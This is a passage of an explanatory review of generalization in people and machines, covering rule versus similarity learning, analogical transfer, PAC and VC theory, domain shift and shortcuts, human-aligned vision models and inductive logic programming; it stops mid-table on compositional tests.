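Milton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 62 people in a brain scanner and included the 52 who learned the training meals well enough. Of those 52, 24 consistently followed the rule, 14 consistently followed similarity and 14 did some of each. Before the experiment, Milton and colleagues had told 29 of the 62 the rule and encouraged the other 33 to use their intuition, but this had no significant effect on which strategy people used. Whole-brain comparisons found no differences between rule-followers and similarity-followers, though a more exploratory analysis found a few.

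Attention to one feature cannot produce the opposites rule, because no single feature gives the answer. Maes and colleagues also consider whether people treat each pair as a stimulus in its own right. That would explain how they learn that A and B together are safe. But a learner who has never seen I and J together can only generalize from I and J separately, both of which caused a reaction. Maes and colleagues trained rats and pigeons on similar problems using sounds, lights and images. The animals learned the training patterns but generalized to new ones by similarity, whereas people in matched experiments followed the rule.

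Even so, people who can learn a rule do not always do so. In *Effects of concurrent load on feature- and rule-based generalization*, undergraduates who gave the allergy task their full attention followed the opposites rule, while those doing a second task at the same time followed similarity. In a second experiment, with 148 people, the distraction mattered during training but not during the test, so it seems to have stopped people from learning the rule.

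What people learn from the same examples can also depend on the order of the examples and on whether the learner tends to look for rules or memorise. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes an experiment by Goldwater and others in which people could learn categories either from colour patterns or from how the parts were arranged. The experimenters used a separate task to identify who tended to look for rules and who tended to memorise examples. The rule-seekers learned the arrangement if examples of the same category usually came one after another, but learned the colours if the categories were mixed. The memorisers learned the colours in both cases.

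### Analogy and the limits of human transfer

A rule such as "pairs have the opposite effect" describes a relation, and relations can carry over between situations that have nothing else in common. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) explains analogy in this way. In her best-known example, someone who understands the solar system learns that an atom is like it. They match the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, so "planets revolve around the sun" becomes "electrons revolve around the nucleus". They do not conclude that the nucleus is yellow or hot, because colour and heat are attributes of a single object. Gentner also argued that people prefer to carry over relations that form a connected system, such as the sun attracting the planets and thereby causing them to revolve around it.

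People can form schemas of such relations and use them, but they are much worse at noticing when one applies. The classic evidence comes from Karl Duncker's problem, in which a doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will do nothing to either. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

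In experiments published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak first gave students a story about a general who has to capture a fortress. No single road can take the whole army, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive at the same time. The army corresponds to the rays in the tumour problem, the fortress to the tumour, and the small groups to the weak rays.

About 10% of students solved the tumour problem without reading such a story. About 30% solved it after reading one, and about 75% did when the experimenter also hinted that the story might help.

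Students with and without the hint had read the same story, so the extra 45 percentage points came from being told to use it. Someone who fails to transfer may therefore have all the knowledge they need, just as someone who succeeds may have stored only examples. The hint also changes what the test measures, because students no longer have to notice the analogy and only have to work out the correspondence.

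People transfer what they learn less easily than is commonly assumed, and they often fail at even simple kinds of transfer. Studies of education, movement and perception have all found that the benefits of practice can disappear when the task or the stimuli change.

Comparing examples helps people apply a shared idea to a new problem. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak had students read two stories with the same solution and describe how they were alike. These students were more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint, especially if they described the general idea of small forces converging on a target. Other researchers have used comparisons between dissimilar cases to teach people relational categories, which include everyday concepts such as robbery and procrastination.

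The main obstacle is that a new situation tends to remind people of old ones that look similar on the surface. A problem about rays reminds people of other medical problems more readily than it reminds them of a story about an army. *The role of surface and structural similarities* reviews several reasons why this may do less harm than expected. Things that look alike often do work alike, people can easily dismiss an irrelevant memory, and a shared word can prompt a comparison they would otherwise miss. The article also reports more encouraging results from experiments with realistic events, such as someone giving away a faulty item to keep the last good one. In other experiments, people who had used an interactive simulation applied its strategy to a very different task whether or not they noticed the resemblance. People may therefore transfer more in daily life than Gick and Holyoak's figures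 suggest.

Edmunds and colleagues looked for the limits of the nearly perfect transfer that Casale found. They trained students to sort boxes containing a line that varied in length and vertical position, then asked them to sort tones that varied in duration and pitch. The correct categories had the same structure in both tasks, with the line's length corresponding to the tone's duration and its vertical position to the tone's pitch. Some students learned categories defined by an easily stated rule, such as "short lines in the top half are A".

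Students who had trained on the boxes sorted the tones no better than untrained students, even when they could have carried over a simple rule. Casale's new patches still had stripes and angles, so people could see at once that the rule applied. But Edmunds and colleagues did not tell their students that the sounds were related to the pictures, so the students may have thought they were starting a new task.

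## Statistical generalization: error on new cases and in new domains

Machine learning researchers can count a model's errors on a test set, but they want to know its error rate over everything the source of the data might produce. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how much can be inferred about that rate from a limited set of examples.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, introduce the theory with a shopper who wants to pick good mangoes at a market in Groningen. The shopper has tasted some mangoes and noted the colour and softness of each. A hypothesis h is any function that takes a colour and a softness and returns "good" or "bad". Its true risk is the probability that it misjudges a random mango from the market's supply, the distribution D:

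L_D(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

where X is the mango's colour and softness and Y is whether it is good. The training error, L_S(h), is the fraction of the tasted mangoes that h misjudges. The generalization gap is the difference between the two, |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|.

If a rule misjudges 4% of the tasted mangoes and 10% of the whole supply, the generalization gap is 6 percentage points. A small gap does not make a rule accurate, since a rule that misjudges half the mangoes in both groups has no gap. The theory assumes that the tasted mangoes and the future ones come independently from the same distribution.

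### How many examples are enough

For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the error rate on the training examples estimates the error rate on new cases from the same distribution, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²), where m is the number of examples.

A learner, however, chooses its hypothesis after seeing the examples, and the one that fits best may only have been lucky. If a million hypotheses guess at random on 20 yes-or-no examples, one of them will probably get all 20 right. The theory therefore asks for enough examples to make the gap small for every hypothesis in the class H at once. The probability that at least one of them has a large gap is at most |H| times the limit for a single hypothesis. Keeping this below a chosen probability of failure,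 δ, requires

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

| Number of hypotheses | Largest gap allowed (ε) | Probability of failure (δ) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,060 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3,833 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6,605 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95,807 |

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but a gap five times smaller takes 25 times as many examples.

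If a learner picks from a million hypotheses after seeing 3,833 examples, we can be 99% sure that its error on new cases from the same source is within 5 percentage points of its training error. Such guarantees are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to δ, the allowed chance that the guarantee fails (here 1%), and "approximately" refers to ε, the allowed gap between the two errors (here 5 percentage points).

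The guarantee covers the error rate but does not identify the function behind it. If the tester in the number game draws only from the numbers the program accepts, "even numbers" and "powers of two" both have a true risk of zero, and more data from that source will not distinguish them. A low risk can also hide a complete failure on one kind of case. A diagnostic model with a 3% error rate might be wrong about every patient with a condition that 3% of patients have.

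### Capacity and the need for assumptions

Many useful hypothesis classes, such as all intervals on a line, are infinite, so counting hypotheses does not work for them. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures a class's flexibility by the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

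Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that a generalization guarantee for every possible distribution exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension, which often equals the number of adjustable parameters. But Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the family of sine curves sin(αx) has one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave with a high enough frequency can fit any labels.

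With a small hypothesis class, error on new cases stays close to training error, but the class may not contain a good hypothesis. This problem is called underfitting. For example, a shopper who considers only "all mangoes are good" and "all mangoes are bad" will soon learn how often each is wrong, but can't use either to pick out the good mangoes. Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which a hypothesis from a flexible class fits accidental patterns in the training data.

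The no-free-lunch theorem shows why a learner must favor some patterns over others. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for 40 of the numbers from 1 to 100, and any pattern of answers is possible for the other 60. For each unseen number, the answer is yes in exactly half of the possible patterns. Averaged over all these patterns, every learner gets 30 of the 60 right. A learner can do better than chance only if its inductive bias suits the patterns it meets.

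Sterkenburg and colleagues think people sometimes read too much into this theorem. Learning theory can still guarantee that, for any class of finite VC dimension, a learner with enough data will find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in the class. Choosing a class that contains a good hypothesis requires knowledge of the subject.

### Networks that memorise and still generalize

Large neural networks seemed to break these rules. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They then gave every training picture a random label and trained the same networks again. These results are for a version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters.

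| Labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89% |
| True | No | 100% | 86% |
| Random | No | 100% | 10% |

The random labels had no pattern to learn, so the network did no better than chance on the test, even though it had memorised every training label. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pictures with random noise, and the networks fitted that too.

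Without regularization (techniques that discourage complicated solutions), the gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the network and training procedure were the same. A bound based only on what the network can represent must cover both cases, so it cannot be below 90 points. Regularization does not explain the difference either, since turning it off lowered test accuracy by only about 3 points.

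Ilievski and colleagues paraphrase an older maxim from the theory, that generalization begins where memorization ends. Zhang's networks were large enough to memorize all their training data, yet they still generalized. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and others described "double descent", in which a model's test error falls as the model gets larger, rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again.

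The usual explanation is that training favors some of the solutions that fit the data over others. This preference, which nobody deliberately built in, is called implicit bias. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, x = (1, 1) with y = 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error. Here the two inputs are equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). This is also the solution with the smallest weights. For the new input (1, 0), it predicts 1, while (101, −99) predicts 101.

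Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the puzzle comes from thinking of inductive bias as a restriction. A learner can instead allow every solution and prefer some to others, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. One example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a larger penalty on higher powers. The model returns a straight line when the data lie on one, but bends to pass through every point when the data are noise.

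Gradient descent may not be necessary for generalization. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and others, who drew network weights at random until they found some that fitted the training data. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones, perhaps because weights that generalize take up far more of the space of weights that fit the training data than weights that don't.

Wilson also gives a bound that copes with large networks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

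true risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

where P(h) is the prior probability of h. If every hypothesis in a finite class has the same prior, this is almost the same as the earlier bound. But the prior can favour hypotheses with short descriptions, and then the penalty depends on how far one can compress the trained network, however many other functions it could have represented.

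If a network trained on 50,000 examples can be compressed to 1,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its error on new cases is at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. For a network with 1.65 million weights stored at 32 bits each, the same formula gives a useless bound of over 1,900 points. Lotfi and others compressed a network with millions of parameters far enough to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

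Sterkenburg and colleagues accept such bounds but doubt that they explain the success of deep learning. A function with a short description in one language may have a long description in another, so the compression bound is only tight if the data have a good solution that is short in the chosen language. In their view, calling the preference for short descriptions "Occam's razor" makes an assumption about the world look like a rule of method. They suggest that the way people collect and organise data may leave simple patterns for a network to find, which could be part of the explanation.

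Wilson cites evidence for the assumption from Goldblum and others that both neural networks and real data tend towards short descriptions. This makes the success of large networks less surprising, but doesn't explain why the world, or people's datasets, should be like that. The simplest function that fits the data also may not be the one the developers wanted.

### When the source changes

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies what happens when the training cases come from one distribution, the source domain, and the new cases come from another, the target domain. One example is a spam filter that is trained on data from one group of users and then has to work for someone else.

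- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. The new user gets more mail from banks, and agrees with the others about which messages are spam.
- **Label shift:** the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. The new user gets five times as much spam of the usual kinds.
- **Concept shift:** the right answer for the same input changes. The new user wants to read the newsletters that the others marked as spam.

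(Usage varies, and some researchers call the last of these "label shift".)

Even label shift changes the error rate of a fixed spam filter. If the filter misses 10% of spam and wrongly blocks 5% of other mail, its error rate is 5.5% for someone whose mail is 10% spam and 7.5% for someone whose mail is 50% spam.

In domain adaptation, the developer has some data from the target domain, often without labels. In domain generalization, the developer has none. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for the case with unlabelled target data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

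e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½d + λ

where e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the error rates of hypothesis h in the source and target domains.

The quantity ½d measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that matter to the class of hypotheses. Any two hypotheses disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs in the class. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled messages, because checking whether two hypotheses disagree does not require the right answers.

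λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. If the source error is 3%, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 15%. But nobody can calculate λ without labels from the target domain, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable". Suppose the new user receives exactly the same mail as the others but has the opposite opinion of every message. The inputs do not differ, so d is zero, and a filter with a 3% source error is wrong 97% of the time. Every hypothesis that is right in one domain is wrong in the other, so λ is 1.

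Developers who use the bound must therefore assume that some hypothesis in the class works well in both domains. In domain generalization, they also cannot measure d. Ilievski and colleagues note that no guarantees exist for out-of-distribution data in the general case.

### Cows on sand

A model can fail in a new domain even when one hypothesis would work well in both the old domain and the new one. For example, in 2018 Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona described image classifiers that recognised cows in pastures but could miss cows on a beach, apparently because they had learned to rely on the grass.

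Grass is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. To see why training can favour it, suppose every picture shows either a cow or a camel, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A hypothesis based on the background is right 95% of the time. One based on the animal's shape, which is sometimes hard to see, is right 90% of the time, so the background hypothesis scores higher on a test from the same source.

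Suppose that in the target domain 95% of the cows are on sand and 95% of the camels are on grass. The shape hypothesis is still right 90% of the time, but the background hypothesis is right only 5% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14% of the source pictures and 86% of the target pictures. With only these two hypotheses in the class, ½d is 0.72 and λ is 0.2, so Ben-David's upper bound on the background hypothesis's target error is 97%, compared with an actual error of 95%.

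Unlabelled pictures from the beach would reveal the sudden disagreement, but not which hypothesis to trust.

Shortcuts are also common in language tasks. Hupkes and colleagues report that scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. They also cite studies finding that models with excellent scores relied on simple heuristics. In one of these, Tom McCoy and others tested models that judge whether one sentence implies another. The models tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first, so they would answer that "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor".

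Whether this is a failure of generalization depends on the purpose of the test. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish practical studies, which test where a model will work, from "intrinsic" ones, which test whether it learned the intended task in the intended way. A developer who will only classify animals in their usual surroundings might accept a model that relies on the grass. By the standard of an intrinsic study, the same model has learned the wrong thing, however high its score. An agent can similarly learn the wrong goal if something else always accompanied the intended one in training.

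### Benchmarks for new domains

Researchers have proposed many training methods to make models ignore shortcuts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. One of its datasets, PACS, has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by a significant margin. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes error on all the training data pooled together.

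WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh and others released in 2021, uses changes that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photos from cameras in new places. Models did much worse in these new settings too, and the methods then available for handling such changes did not close the gap.

Some later methods do beat ERM, though not by much. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports these accuracies on PACS.

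| Style left out of training | ERM | IRM | SAGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 86.2% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Cartoons | 76.0% | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| Photos | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Sketches | 77.1% | 71.1% | 81.0% |
| Average | 83.8% | 81.1% | 86.4% |

IRM (invariant risk minimization) tries to rule out shortcuts like grass directly, by looking for features that predict the answer equally well in every training domain, but it did worse than ERM. SAGM, which steers training toward solutions that still work after small changes to the weights, gained 2.6 points on average. ERM's accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. It scored 47.2% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photos from Beery's study, and 41.6% on DomainNet, where its accuracy ranged from 13% to 61% depending on which style was left out of training.

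Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beat ERM by 2 to 4 points on three datasets when most of the network was frozen, so training could not change the features extracted from an image. When the whole network was trained in another test, the two methods scored about the same, at 95.0% and 95.1%. That test used photos, the easiest style in PACS, so the result may not hold for sketches.

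Combining several models is more reliable. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions or weights of many models generally beats ERM, but this requires training them all, 18 in its comparison. Outside image recognition, too, tests on data from the same source as the training data can greatly overestimate performance. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports this for models that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors.

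### What is new to a model that has seen the internet?

All these benchmarks assume that the tester knows what the model has already seen. Sketches are new to a model trained only on photos, but the web contains many sketches. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and it did far better than earlier classifiers on supposedly out-of-distribution pictures.

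*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) attributes CLIP's apparent success in new domains mainly to the variety of its training data. It cites an experiment by Mayilvahanan and others, who trained CLIP models on web images after removing the styles that appear in the tests. Performance fell to about the level of older classifiers. Much of CLIP's apparent success therefore came from domains that were not new to it. However, including a style in training did not always help the models recognise kinds of object that they had never seen in that style.

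*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also warns that leaks from the training data often compromise tests of large pretrained models. The problem is worse when the developer does not publish the data, because outsiders cannot check what it contains.

Hupkes and colleagues' classification by training stage is useful here. Applied to a classifier of animal pictures, it gives four possibilities. (Pretraining is the first, general stage.)

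| Where the data change | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Between training and test | A network with no pretraining learns from photos, then classifies sketches | Little, if the tester has all the training data |
| Between fine-tuning and test | A pretrained network fine-tunes on photos, then classifies sketches | Whether pretraining included sketches |
| Between pretraining and further training | A network pretrained on web images fine-tunes on X-rays, then classifies other X-rays from the same hospital | How much the result owes to each stage |
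| Between pretraining and test | A pretrained network classifies sketches without further training | Whether the sketches are new at all |

Hupkes and colleagues also classify some shifts as "assumed", meaning that researchers presume the distributions differ without comparing them. Testers often can't do better when a model's training data is secret. "Out-of-distribution" still has a clear meaning for such a model, but testers may be unable to establish that it applies.

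### People, machines and distorted images

People can usually still tell what a picture shows when it is blurred or covered in noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave people and neural networks the same distorted pictures to classify. The networks were about as accurate as people on clean pictures, but their accuracy fell faster as the distortion increased. Training on one kind of distortion made the networks better than people at that kind but hardly helped with others. For example, a network that had learned to classify pictures covered in black and white specks could still fail on pictures with uniform grey noise, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

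Much of this gap has since closed. In 2021, Geirhos and others found that the best models, most of them trained on far more data, matched or beat people on most of their distorted pictures. As with CLIP, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better generalization and how much from more varied training data.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues suspected that vision models were fragile partly because they organise concepts differently from people (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025). The models were fairly good at telling which dog breeds look alike, but bad at broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One standard model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

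They began with existing data from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and choose the one that least belongs. If someone shown a dog, a fish and a chair picks the chair, they have judged the dog and the fish to be the most similar pair. This is psychological similarity, as in Shepard's work, but measured by people's choices instead of by how often they confuse one stimulus with another.

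There were too few human judgments to train large models directly, so Muttenthaler and colleagues proceeded in three steps.

1. They adjusted the internal representations of one large vision model to predict the human choices, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" agreed with people's choices 61.7% of the time. People's own inconsistency limits the best possible score to about 66.7%.
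2. They used the teacher to sort the images of ImageNet, a large photo collection, into broad groups. They then built sets of three images, two from one group and one from another, and had the teacher judge the similarity of each pair.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for changing their original weights too much.

To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority choice between 36% and 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After fine-tuning, the models agreed with it between 66% and 69% of the time. An individual agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the fine-tuned models predicted the majority choice better than a typical person did. The models also became less certain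 on the questions that people took longer to answer.

The fine-tuned models also did better on ordinary machine learning tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave several models one labelled example of each class in each of ten datasets and asked them to classify other images. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved for every model on BREEDS, where the test images come from different subgroups of each class than the training images. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photos that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

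These gains are evidence of a link between the psychological and statistical notions of generalization. The fine-tuning rewarded agreement with human similarity judgments, not correct answers on the later tests, yet error rates on new cases fell. A plausible reason is that a model that represents lizards as similar to other animals can learn "animal" from one picture of a lizard, while a model that represents them as similar to plants will apply the label to plants too.

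The link has limits. Accuracy did not improve in 8 of the 40 one-example cases. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that perfect agreement with human judgments might not be desirable, because those judgments contain mistakes and may vary between cultures. In their title, "alignment" means agreement with people about which things are similar. A model could agree in this way and still not act as people intend.

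## Rule inference in symbolic and neurosymbolic AI

In logic, one rule can be more general than another before anyone has tried either on a new case. "Even numbers" is more general than "powers of two from 2 upwards", and "red" is more general than "red circle". *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, part of an AI textbook, defines hypothesis h₁ as more general than h₂ if h₂ implies h₁.

Some pairs of hypotheses have no order. There are red squares and blue circles, so neither "red" nor "circle" covers everything the other does.

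Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules, uses this ordering to organise its search for a rule.

### Version spaces

In 1982 Tom Mitchell described a method that keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, a set he called the version space. Suppose that objects are large or small, red or blue, and circles or squares. A hypothesis fixes one or more of these attributes and leaves any others open, as in Bruner's card task, or leaves all three open and accepts any object. Each attribute can be fixed at either of its two values or left open, so there are 3³ = 27 hypotheses.

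| Example | Does it fit the concept? | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | Yes | 8, from "large red circle" to "anything" |
| Small red circle | Yes | 4: "red circle", "red", "circle" and "anything" |
| Large blue circle | No | 2: "red circle" and "red" |

The learner can store only the most specific and the most general hypotheses that fit the examples, because every hypothesis between them also fits. Positive examples broaden the most specific hypotheses, and negative examples narrow the most general ones.

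After the three examples, "red circle" and "red" both accept the two red circles and reject all four blue objects. They differ on the two red squares, so more circles or blue squares won't show which rule is correct. To choose between them, the learner needs the label of a red square, or a bias such as a preference for the narrower rule. Developers face the same ambiguity when an AI system's training fits two different goals.

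The remaining rules can agree and still be wrong. The rule "red or small" also fits all three examples, and it accepts a small blue circle, which both remaining rules reject. The learner never considered this rule because its hypotheses could not contain "or". But if the learner allowed every possible set of objects as a hypothesis, it would have no basis for any prediction, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

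One wrong label can also make the learner permanently discard the correct rule. If someone mistakenly says that the small red circle does not fit, the learner ends up with "large red circle" and "large and red", and no later example can bring back "red circle". *Generalizing Version Spaces* describes this requirement of strict consistency with the data as the method's fundamental limitation. It proposes instead building a version space from each piece of information and intersecting them. These version spaces can contain any set of hypotheses with clear boundaries, including hypotheses that do not fit every example exactly.

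### Learning rules about relations

Some concepts, such as "grandparent", describe a relation between people rather than an attribute of a single object, such as colour or size. Around 1970 Gordon Plotkin worked out how to generalize statements about relations. His method finds the least general generalization of two statements, which is the most specific statement that covers both. It keeps whatever the two statements share and replaces each pair of differing terms with a variable, using the same variable whenever the same pair recurs. For example, "Ann trusts Ann" and "Bob trusts Bob" become "X trusts X", which is more specific than "X trusts Y".

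Suppose a learner knows two families. Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Carl's parent, and Ann is Carl's grandparent. Dana is Eve's parent, Eve is Finn's parent, and Dana is Finn's grandparent. With an arrow for "if" and a comma for "and", the two cases are

grandparent(Ann, Carl) ← parent(Ann, Bob), parent(Bob, Carl)

grandparent(Dana, Finn) ← parent(Dana, Eve), parent(Eve, Finn)

Replacing Ann and Dana with X, Bob and Eve with Y, and Carl and Finn with Z gives

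grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)

This is the usual definition of a grandparent, and it covers every family. (The full procedure also pairs facts that do not correspond, such as Ann and Bob with Eve and Finn. This adds two conditions, which turn out to be redundant.)

A rule subsumes another if replacing its variables turns it into the other rule or part of it. The grandparent rule subsumes both family cases. Cropper and Dumančić (2020) explain in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* that most systems compare rules this way, instead of checking whether one logically implies the other, because no algorithm can decide every question of implication between such rules. Subsumption is always decidable, but it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case.

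Subsumption misses some implications. "If n is on the list, so is n + 1" implies "if n is on the list, so is n + 2", but replacing variables cannot turn the first rule into part of the second. According to *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021), subsumption and implication differ only for rules that can apply to their own results, as the first rule can.

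Plotkin's work became a foundation of inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples. An ILP learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It looks for a hypothesis H such that

B and H together imply every example in E⁺

B and H together imply no example in E⁻

Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, add that the background knowledge B alone must not explain the positive examples, or there would be nothing to learn. In their family example, B defines a grandfather as the father of a parent, but does not define "parent". B also states that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice. Given the positive examples that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice, the learner might guess that mothers are parents.

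The guess explains both examples, but it doesn't make Henry a parent of Jane. The learner would need an example with a grandfather on the father's side to find out that fathers are parents too. A hypothesis can therefore satisfy the logical conditions and still be too narrow.

ILP can learn programs as well as definitions. Cropper and Dumančić give three examples of finding the last letter of a word: "machine" gives e, "learning" gives g and "algorithm" gives m. A learner with background knowledge about the first item of a list and the rest of the list can infer two rules. If nothing follows the first item, that item is the last one. Otherwise, the last item of the list is the last item of the rest.

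The three training words have seven, eight and nine letters, but the rules cover words of any length, and one can prove this without testing any. Cropper and Dumančić contrast this with neural networks from 2016 that learned to add 10-digit numbers and could also add 20-digit ones, but did far worse on 100-digit ones.

### What people have to supply

The grandparent learner found a short rule because someone had given it the relation "parent". With only "mother" and "father", it would need four rules, one for each combination, such as the mother of a father. Some ILP systems can invent a missing relation like "parent", but this makes the search harder.

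Background knowledge also affects which program a learner finds. Muggleton and De Raedt report that ILP systems learned quicksort, an efficient way to sort a list, from as few as six to ten examples. But the systems already had procedures for splitting a list around a chosen item and for joining lists, which are most of the algorithm. A learner given definitions of "permutation" and "sorted" instead can easily learn a program that tries different orders until it finds a sorted one. Both programs sort every list correctly, but the second can be extremely slow, because even ten items have 3.6 million possible orders.

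The number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of relations, variables and conditions allowed. Ten two-place relations and four variables give 160 possible conditions, which form about 670,000 different sets of three. Developers therefore restrict which relations, how many variables and how many conditions a rule may contain. These limits must be loose enough to include the right rule but tight enough to keep the search from taking too long. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025), which concerns rules with degrees of certainty, reports that its learning problem is at least NP-complete.

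ILP handles wrong labels better than Mitchell's original method because most ILP systems no longer require a rule to fit every example. Aleph, a widely used system, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. A rule that covers 40 positive examples and 3 negative ones scores 37, so it beats a rule that covers 30 positive examples and no negative ones. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses FastLAS2, which can give each example its own penalty for being left unexplained, so developers can treat some examples as more reliable than others.

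Such scores make learning practical, but a rule that is allowed exceptions no longer has to fit every training example. Whether it will be right about new examples is again a statistical question.

A newer approach uses a neural network to find the rules. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes a model that learns to infer rules during pretraining, then does so in new domains without further training. Its rules are lists of alternatives, such as "red and round, or small and square", which people can read and check. This approach involves two kinds of generalization: from pretraining to new domains, where only tests can show how often the model finds a good rule, and from a rule to the cases it covers, which logic determines.

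### The dispute over new combinations

Explicit rules also make it easy to handle new combinations of known parts, an ability called compositional generalization. A program with one rule for "jump" and another for "twice" can carry out "jump twice" the first time it receives the command.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". If thinking works by applying rules to symbols, people can understand both because the sentences have the same parts and structure. A network that learns associations might master one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in an associative network guarantees systematic behavior. They did not deny that a network could ever behave systematically, as *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of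 meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

The two main replies were that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed and that more sophisticated networks could do better.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument experimentally. Their SCAN dataset has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and jumping, and "jump thrice" means jumping three times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on SCAN. These networks read a command one word at a time and were then the standard choice for language tasks.

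The results depended on how they divided the commands between training and test. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Even when they trained on about 840 commands (4%), a network reached about 93%. But when they trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 or more, the best one scored 20.8%. Giving this network the correct length of each answer raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

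*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports two other tests that required recurrent networks to use a known word in new combinations.

| Test | What the network saw in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random selection of commands | 100% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and other verbs in every combination | 12.5% |
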